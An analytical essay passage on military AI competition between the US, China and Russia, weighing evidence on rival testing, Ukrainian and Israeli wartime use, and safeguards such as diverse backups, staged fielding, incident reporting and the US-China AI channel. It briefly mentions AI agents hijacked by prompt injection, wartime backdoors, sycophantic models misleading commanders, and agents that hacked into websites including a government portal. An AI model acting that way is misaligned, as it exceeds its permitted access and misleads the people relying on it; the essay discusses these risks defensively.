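Procurement records give more direct evidence of practice. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many required delivery within three to six months. Most of the projects had small budgets and were probably experiments, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system, so the short deadlines are limited evidence that China moves fast. Hegseth gave the seven main projects in his strategy six months to produce a first demonstration, so the two militaries' timetables for early trials look similar.

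Some of the requests were for safeguards, such as tools to detect backdoors and intruders in networks. Many of the requests required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which keeps out some of the newest companies. Another CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years and found that state-owned firms and research institutes with long ties to the military were still the leading contractors.

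Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the PLA adopted the products or how well they worked. Outsiders would also find it hard to check the researchers' reading of the requests, because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld the references. Brookings, a US think tank, had also concluded in a 2020 paper that nobody could say with high confidence how much autonomy the PLA had fielded.

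There is some evidence that China's military is adopting AI rapidly. Recorded Future (2025), a US cyber intelligence company, judged that the PLA had very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. Its evidence that the PLA used them for intelligence was that a contractor claimed to have supplied one. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reports that in August China presented software that helps commanders and pilots prioritise targets. The presentation does not prove that combat units depend on the software or that it was poorly tested.

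### Chinese military writers on trust and control

Chinese specialists worry about many of the same failures as their American counterparts. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) analysed 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 by officers, defence engineers and academics. Some of the writers feared that untrustworthy AI would hit friendly forces or civilians, or start or escalate a war. They complained that the PLA lacked standards for testing AI, that tests were expensive, and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

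They were also short of data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. According to authors at the Dalian Naval Academy, some military data still existed only on paper. These complaints suggest that the PLA's testing was weak, but also that people inside the system saw this as a problem. Bresnick does not claim that the authors had any influence, and censorship may have removed harsher criticism.

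A larger body of evidence comes from *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched its articles for statements that a human commander keeps final authority over operations that use AI. He found 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Over the same period, articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share containing such statements grew slightly, from about 5 to 6 per cent.

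Lim searched for keywords rather than interpreting each article, and everything in the newspaper has official approval. The articles therefore show what the PLA tells its officers, but not what the officers do. They are still more informative than a statement to the United Nations because their main audience is the PLA itself.

The same newspaper has published arguments for both speed and caution. Liu's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* describes a spring 2026 commentary that urged the PLA to adopt AI faster. In June, another writer warned that models which tell users what they want to hear were a "severe threat" to command decisions, as Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. Chinese analysts also drew a lesson about systemic vulnerability from the Iran war, and Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it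 is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes their interest in backup command posts and in local posts that can keep working after losing contact with headquarters.

### Whether Chinese officers can exercise control

Human control requires competent people who can safely refuse a machine's advice, and Xi's purges have made such people scarcer. Five of the six officers he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone, and the sixth made his career in discipline inspection rather than command. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for weak officers. This supports Emil Michael's claim about China better than the purges alone do, although *PLA Daily* has consistently rejected the idea that AI could take over a commander's authority.

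Lim argues that the purges may also spoil the data. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear have a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness, and software that relies on their reports will repeat the exaggeration. Systems that work mainly from radar or satellite images are much less exposed. His evidence is indirect, but disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness", so China's leaders evidently know that false reporting occurs. *PLA Daily* often discusses faulty data and sometimes false reports, but in about 57,000 articles Lim found none that connected the pressure on officers to the quality of data for military AI.

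Most comparisons of the two countries' safeguards leave out whether subordinates can report bad news, which is China's weak point if Lim is right. This weakness would make Chinese AI less reliable as well as less controlled, so it is a reason to fear an accident or a miscalculation, but it gives little reason to think that China is gaining an advantage by being careless.

### Russia

In 2022 the Russian defence ministry approved a policy on developing and using weapons that use AI, and Russia presented it at UN talks the next year. Under the policy, people remain responsible, but Russian diplomats maintain that each state should choose its own form of human control. Outsiders cannot easily tell when a state has broken a rule that lets it choose its own form of control.

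Battlefield evidence about Russian drones comes largely from Ukraine, which has a motive to emphasise the threat but can also examine wrecks. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself. It identified the drone's computer as a Chinese product with an Nvidia processor. Engineers can learn from a wreck what hardware a drone carried and perhaps what its software could do, but not how Russia tested it or what limits commanders set on where it could search for targets.

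### Wartime practice in Ukraine and Israel

The best evidence for learning by use comes from Ukraine. Electronic jamming often cuts the link between a pilot and a small attack drone, so developers added software that steers the drone over the last stretch after the pilot chooses a target. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another US think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The figures are based on accounts from people involved in the work, not on a controlled trial. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that the United States was still learning from Ukraine's ability to adapt on the battlefield.

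Ukraine also simplified its approval of new drones during the war, and much of the testing now happens at the front. This approach suits drones because they are cheap, misses are obvious, and developers can change the software within weeks. In the arrangement Bondar describes, the pilot also still chooses the target, which is a safeguard. Ukraine's experience is much weaker evidence for rushing an intelligence model into several agencies, where faults may stay hidden.

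Israel's use of Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as militants, shows how a program can pass a test and still make many errors. According to *+972* magazine, the army approved its wide use after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred people early in the war and found that the program was right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, about 1,000 of every 10,000 people marked would be wrongly identified unless a later check caught the errors. The Israeli military denies that Lavender produced a list of confirmed targets and calls it a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

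Other safeguards weakened at the same time. The *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that, within hours of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, Israel gave mid-ranking officers authority to order strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. The shock of the attack and the demand for more targets can explain this change, whereas a technological race cannot, because Hamas was not competing with Israel in AI. A rival whose safeguards hold in peacetime may likewise drop them in the first days of a war.

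### How each side can overestimate the other's recklessness

A state learns nothing from a rival's silence about testing if the rival would keep any results secret. What the rival does publish is misleading, because armed forces like to show off new weapons and rarely announce the tests that delayed them.

Planning for the worst case makes this more dangerous. Suppose two states both test new systems for eight months, but each can estimate the other's testing time only to within a factor of two, or between four and 16 months. If each assumes the lowest figure and matches it, both cut their testing to four months, and the same reasoning next time cuts it to two. Neither state was reckless at the start, but each would now be right to think that the other tests far less than it used to.

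Chinese experts have made this kind of error about the United States. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* examined 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 and found that their authors tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes by relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. They often cited the supposed gap as a reason for China to go faster. CSET compares their fears to American fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Sam Bresnick said on the Lawfare podcast that Americans worry that China is catching up, while people in China worry that they are still behind and that the gap may be widening.

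The war with Iran probably strengthened such fears. The *PLA Daily* commentary that called for speed said the United States and Israel had used AI throughout their operations, from analyzing intelligence to assessing the results. The Defense Post's *China Adviser Warns AI Gap With US After Khamenei Killing* reports that Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist who advises Beijing, also took the campaign as proof that China must move faster. American accounts still conflict on how much AI contributed to choosing targets, so the Chinese commentators may have been reacting to an exaggerated account of its role.

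The two governments also make similar accusations against each other. In NSPM-11, the White House accused competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight. Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that in March the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticised the "unrestricted application of AI by the military" when asked about the United States. In making these accusations, neither government mentioned the other's published rules on human judgement.

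Some of the fears may still be correct. China has no public equivalent of the congressional auditors who exposed gaps in the Pentagon's oversight, so serious lapses could go unreported for years. In The Washington Times (2025), the China specialist Larry Wortzel argues that Beijing's restraint on nuclear weapons does not extend to ordinary combat, where PLA writings show an "aggressive push" to use AI in finding and striking targets.

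The history of biological weapons shows that trust in a rival's promises can be misplaced. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world, and Western governments did not learn its true scale until scientists defected around the end of the Cold War. One of them, Ken Alibek, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. This false belief helped to justify the Soviet cheating.

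Soviet recklessness endangered the Soviet Union's own people and made haste no safer for other states. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, reportedly because workers had not replaced a filter, and killed at least 66 people. A careless rival can raise d, the harm from delay, if its haste gives it weapons that work, but its carelessness does not reduce f, the chance that a state's own untested system will fail.

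## Measures that reduce the vulnerability

Many precautions are worth taking whatever a rival does. To judge each one, it helps to ask which failure it addresses, how much it reduces speed or capability, and whether a state would keep it if its rival did not.

### Backups that fail differently

A second AI supplier protects a ministry against shared errors only if the two systems differ in whatever causes those errors. The Airbus A320, an airliner that pilots steer through computers, was built with such differences. Its two kinds of flight-control computer have different processors and come from different manufacturers, and separate teams wrote their software. If all the computers fail, the pilots can use mechanical controls to keep the aircraft stable while they try to restart the computers.

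A ministry could back up a language model with another kind of software, or check satellite images against radar. To find out whether the two systems fail independently, it could give both the same 1,000 test cases. If each misses 5 per cent and their failures are unrelated, they should have only two or three misses in common. If a fifth of each system's failures have a common cause, they will have about 12 in common. The ministry has to pay for two systems and train staff on both, and the backup may be worse than the main system. It would still want the backup even if its rival had none, but a backup that is rarely used is easy to cut from the budget.

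The last backup is people who can do the work without AI. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in an attack that Ukraine blamed on Russia. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the substations still had manual switches and the engineers knew how to use them.

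A headquarters can test its fallback by switching AI off without warning, first for a day and later for a week, and timing how long staff take to produce a usable plan. If analysts can process 40 targets a day by hand, the headquarters passes only if commanders also have a plan for a campaign at that pace. Drills take up working time, but they don't reduce a state's wartime capability, so it has little reason to stop them just because a rival holds none.

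### Limits on AI agents

Armed forces already limit what one trusted person can do. Under the US military's two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. This way, one person's mistake or disloyalty is not enough to cause a disaster.

A ministry can limit an AI agent in a similar way, so that an attacker who hijacks it with a prompt injection can do little harm. The agent might draft a supply order but lack the password to send it, or have access to a file only while it works on one task. It could take easily reversed steps, such as sorting documents, without approval. Staff would need to approve only the steps they can't undo, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading what they approve.

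These limits make agents slower and less useful. A state may be tempted to loosen them if a rival's agents seem to work faster, but its own agents would still be as easy to hijack.

### Staged fielding and repeated tests

Staged fielding means giving a system more authority as its record improves. Until 1985, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. The Federal Aviation Administration then began to allow two hours for aircraft whose engines shut down no more than about once per 20,000 hours of running. From 1988, it allowed three hours if the rate was no more than about once per 50,000 hours.

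A ministry could try a model in exercises, then in one unit, and then across a command. If the model makes no serious error in n independent uses, the ministry can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about

3/n

A model that makes no errors in 300 uses probably has an error rate below 1 in 100, and one that makes none in 3,000 probably has a rate below 1 in 1,000. A unit that uses a model 100 times a day would need 30 days to reach 3,000 uses, and someone would have to check every answer.

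The Pentagon's rule that new models should arrive within 30 days of release is compatible with staged fielding if one unit gets the model first and the others wait. But suppliers replace their models every few months, and the count starts again each time. The formula also assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, so it gives no assurance about a backdoor that an enemy is saving for a war. Staged fielding is the measure here that a state is most likely to drop under competition, because its main drawback is delay.

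A system that passed its first tests can also get worse. Nuclear power plants typically start their emergency diesel generators about once a month, because an idle generator may have an unnoticed fault. Suppose such a fault appears on average once in 1,000 days and engineers repair it as soon as a test reveals it. The generator would then be out of order about 1.5 per cent of the time with monthly tests and about 16 per cent with yearly tests.

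AI models also need to be retested when, for example, a supplier updates them or an enemy adopts new camouflage. Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative AI has made obsolete the traditional practice of testing a system once and then using it indefinitely. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those models are now old, but the wide range is a reason for a ministry to test each model on the work it will do.

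Repeated testing takes staff and computing power but need not delay a system's first use. Kane and Chaudhry argue that it can help adoption, because operators learn to distrust and bypass a model if nobody has identified its weaknesses. They criticise NSPM-11 for making assurance one of its four pillars without naming an office to provide it or funding it.

### Reporting incidents

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles Airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

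The United States set up a national reporting system for aviation in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots might not confess to the regulator that can suspend their licences. NASA removes names from the reports, and pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoid a penalty.

A similar system for reporting AI near misses could stop one agency from repeating another's mistake. An analyst who approved a bad recommendation and caught it just in time has as much reason to keep quiet as a pilot after a near miss. The reports would have to be secret because they would reveal weaknesses to an enemy, but secrecy would limit who could learn from them. Reporting causes little delay, and a state benefits from it even if its rival has no such system. The system would be hardest to run in armed forces whose officers fear punishment for reporting bad news, as Chinese officers may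 after Xi Jinping's purges.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

In a RAND paper, Jackson argues that such measures can help a country win. He borrows a distinction between a sprint to develop advanced AI and a marathon to benefit from using it. Success in the marathon depends on the net benefit, after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that loses the sprint could therefore overtake the winner if it manages the risks better.

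Suppose one state gains 10 units a year from AI but loses 4 of them to incidents. A more careful state starts two years later, also gains 10 a year, and loses only 1. After t years (t ≥ 2), the first state has 6t and the careful state has 9(t − 2). The two are equal after six years, and the careful state is ahead after that.

But the fast state leads for the first six years, and a war might come in that time. After three years, the fast state has 18 and the careful state has 9. The fast state may also learn from its accidents. If this cuts its losses from 4 to 1 after the third year, the careful state never catches up. Jackson accepts that adopters learn from missteps, but says they could lose a lot in the process. His argument is therefore strongest if the fast state keeps having accidents or has one so large that it takes years to recover. He supports it with hypothetical scenarios rather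 than evidence from countries that have competed this way.

Officials also have little incentive to act on the argument, because the benefits come late and are largely avoided accidents. The Pentagon's monthly reports on its main AI projects measure speed. Hegseth could add resilience figures that drills and tests would produce anyway, such as how many planted errors staff caught and how long a unit took to resume work after losing its AI.

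Removing safeguards does not guarantee speed either. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of those projects, even though its Barrier Removal Board had been able to waive internal rules since January. They do not say why, but the rules were probably not the only obstacle.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

A state alone can't prevent a crisis between two warning systems. In September 2026 the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI under the current US administration, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents,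 as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost the same, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence".

The channel might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. Such an intrusion is plausible, as OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

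The announcements did not specify what counts as an incident or who would answer the calls. These details matter because a warning can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice to the crews. A government may also refuse to answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

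The AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, and the armed forces hold separate talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss this work, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A separate memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished in November, partly because US officials disagreed about it. The AI channel will be a slow way to warn of a fault in missile-tracking software if it ends at the Treasury.

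聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the US-China AI dialogue. By early December, there was no public account of what that round had achieved. A dialogue channel hardly reduces either side's speed or capability, but it is useless unless both sides keep it open.

### Shared methods of testing

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same report notes that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

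There is a precedent for helping a rival to be safe. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks that prevent detonation without a code. American officials described the idea publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too.

States could exchange methods for testing AI systems, such as checking whether an agent stops when told to, while keeping the results for their own systems secret. This would help with accidents that can cross borders. The main risks are that better tests could also help a rival build better weapons, and that some methods for finding a model's weaknesses can also be used to attack it. A state that shared a test could still use it even if its rival never did, so it would have no reason to stop testing its own systems, though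 it might share less in future.

### Promises about military use

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) says only that AI should always remain under human control. The military pledge did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

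Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, notes that it is unclear whether the pledge would require a commander to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, the pledge rules out a war that software starts by itself, which no government is known to want. It would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because about three dozen people took part in the steps before the launch. Both states could keep such a promise without changing much, so it would be easy to agree to but would give limited protection.

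As international commitments on military AI have become more detailed, the strongest military powers have stopped endorsing them. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more specific document, including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration of 20 principles. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China refused.

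The non-binding principles included human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and operator training. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", since they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. Most of the principles would help a state even if nobody else followed them, because untested weapons and untrained operators endanger its own forces.

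The United Nations process on autonomous weapons is meant to produce firmer rules. States have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. Many favour banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. The group holding the talks works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement, and Russia maintains that existing law is enough. China supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its definition includes features that few armies would want, such as being impossible to stop once started. The group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

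The UN General Assembly can act by majority. In late 2025, more than 150 states voted for a resolution urging progress on autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against, although the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

States that want to ban autonomous weapons could write a treaty without the major powers, as states did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided to leave the treaty because they thought they might need mines against Russia, which was not bound by it. States might likewise leave a ban on autonomous weapons if a nearby rival had rejected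 it.

### What inspectors could check

A state is more likely to keep a burdensome limit if it can see that its rival is keeping it too. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors checked compliance with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. The missiles carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons the warheads gave off.

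Nothing comparable works for software. Two drones may have the same body, camera and computer, while only one needs a pilot's approval before it attacks. The difference may be a single setting, which a technician could change on every drone after the inspectors had left. Inspectors would learn more by reading the code, but they might also learn how to defeat the weapon, so an army is unlikely to let them. Even full access would not settle the matter. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for working out what happens inside an AI model cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

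They also point out that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology may change considerably while diplomats negotiate. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even limits on weapons that inspectors can count are hard to preserve. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

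Some limits connected with AI do have physical signs:

- **Training the largest models.** This takes huge data centres, whose buildings, power lines and cooling equipment satellites can see. A limit on their size would be easier to check than a limit on targeting software, which can run on a few computers.
- **Uncrewed nuclear weapons.** Inspectors could see whether a bomber has a cockpit, though not whether its crew can overrule the software. Russia would probably oppose a broad ban, because it is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo.
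- **Where weapons operate.** Two states could keep armed drones a certain distance from a border or from each other's ships. Radar could detect many breaches, whether a person or a program was in control.

States could also make their records easier to trust after an accident. Each day, a state could send its rival a cryptographic hash of its AI system's log, which would not reveal the log's contents. If one of its AI agents later got into the rival's network, the state could hand over the relevant log, and the rival could compute the hash to check that nobody had changed the log since the hash was sent. A matching hash would not prove that the original log was complete or accurate. But a government that wanted to fake an accident would have to prepare the false record in advance, which is harder than inventing an explanation afterwards.
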